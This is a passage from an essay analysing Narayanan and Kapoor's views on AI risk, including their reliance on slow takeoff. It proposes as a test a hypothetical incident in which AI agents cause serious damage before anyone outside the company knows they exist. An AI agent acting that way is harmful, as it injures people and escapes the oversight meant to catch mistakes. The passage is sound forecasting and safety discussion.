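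But while Narayanan and Kapoor lost confidence in companies, they still expected progress to be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes. Narayanan told Cotra that slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise in AI's power, was "core to my thinking", and he relies on it both when he predicts that advanced AI will come late and when he argues that it will be safe. The incidents didn't overturn that premise, so they can't show whether he would abandon both conclusions without it. A better test would be an incident that did serious damage before anyone outside the company knew such agents existed. If Narayanan and Kapoor then became much more worried but still expected the economy to take decades to change, their two conclusions would be more independent than they now appear.
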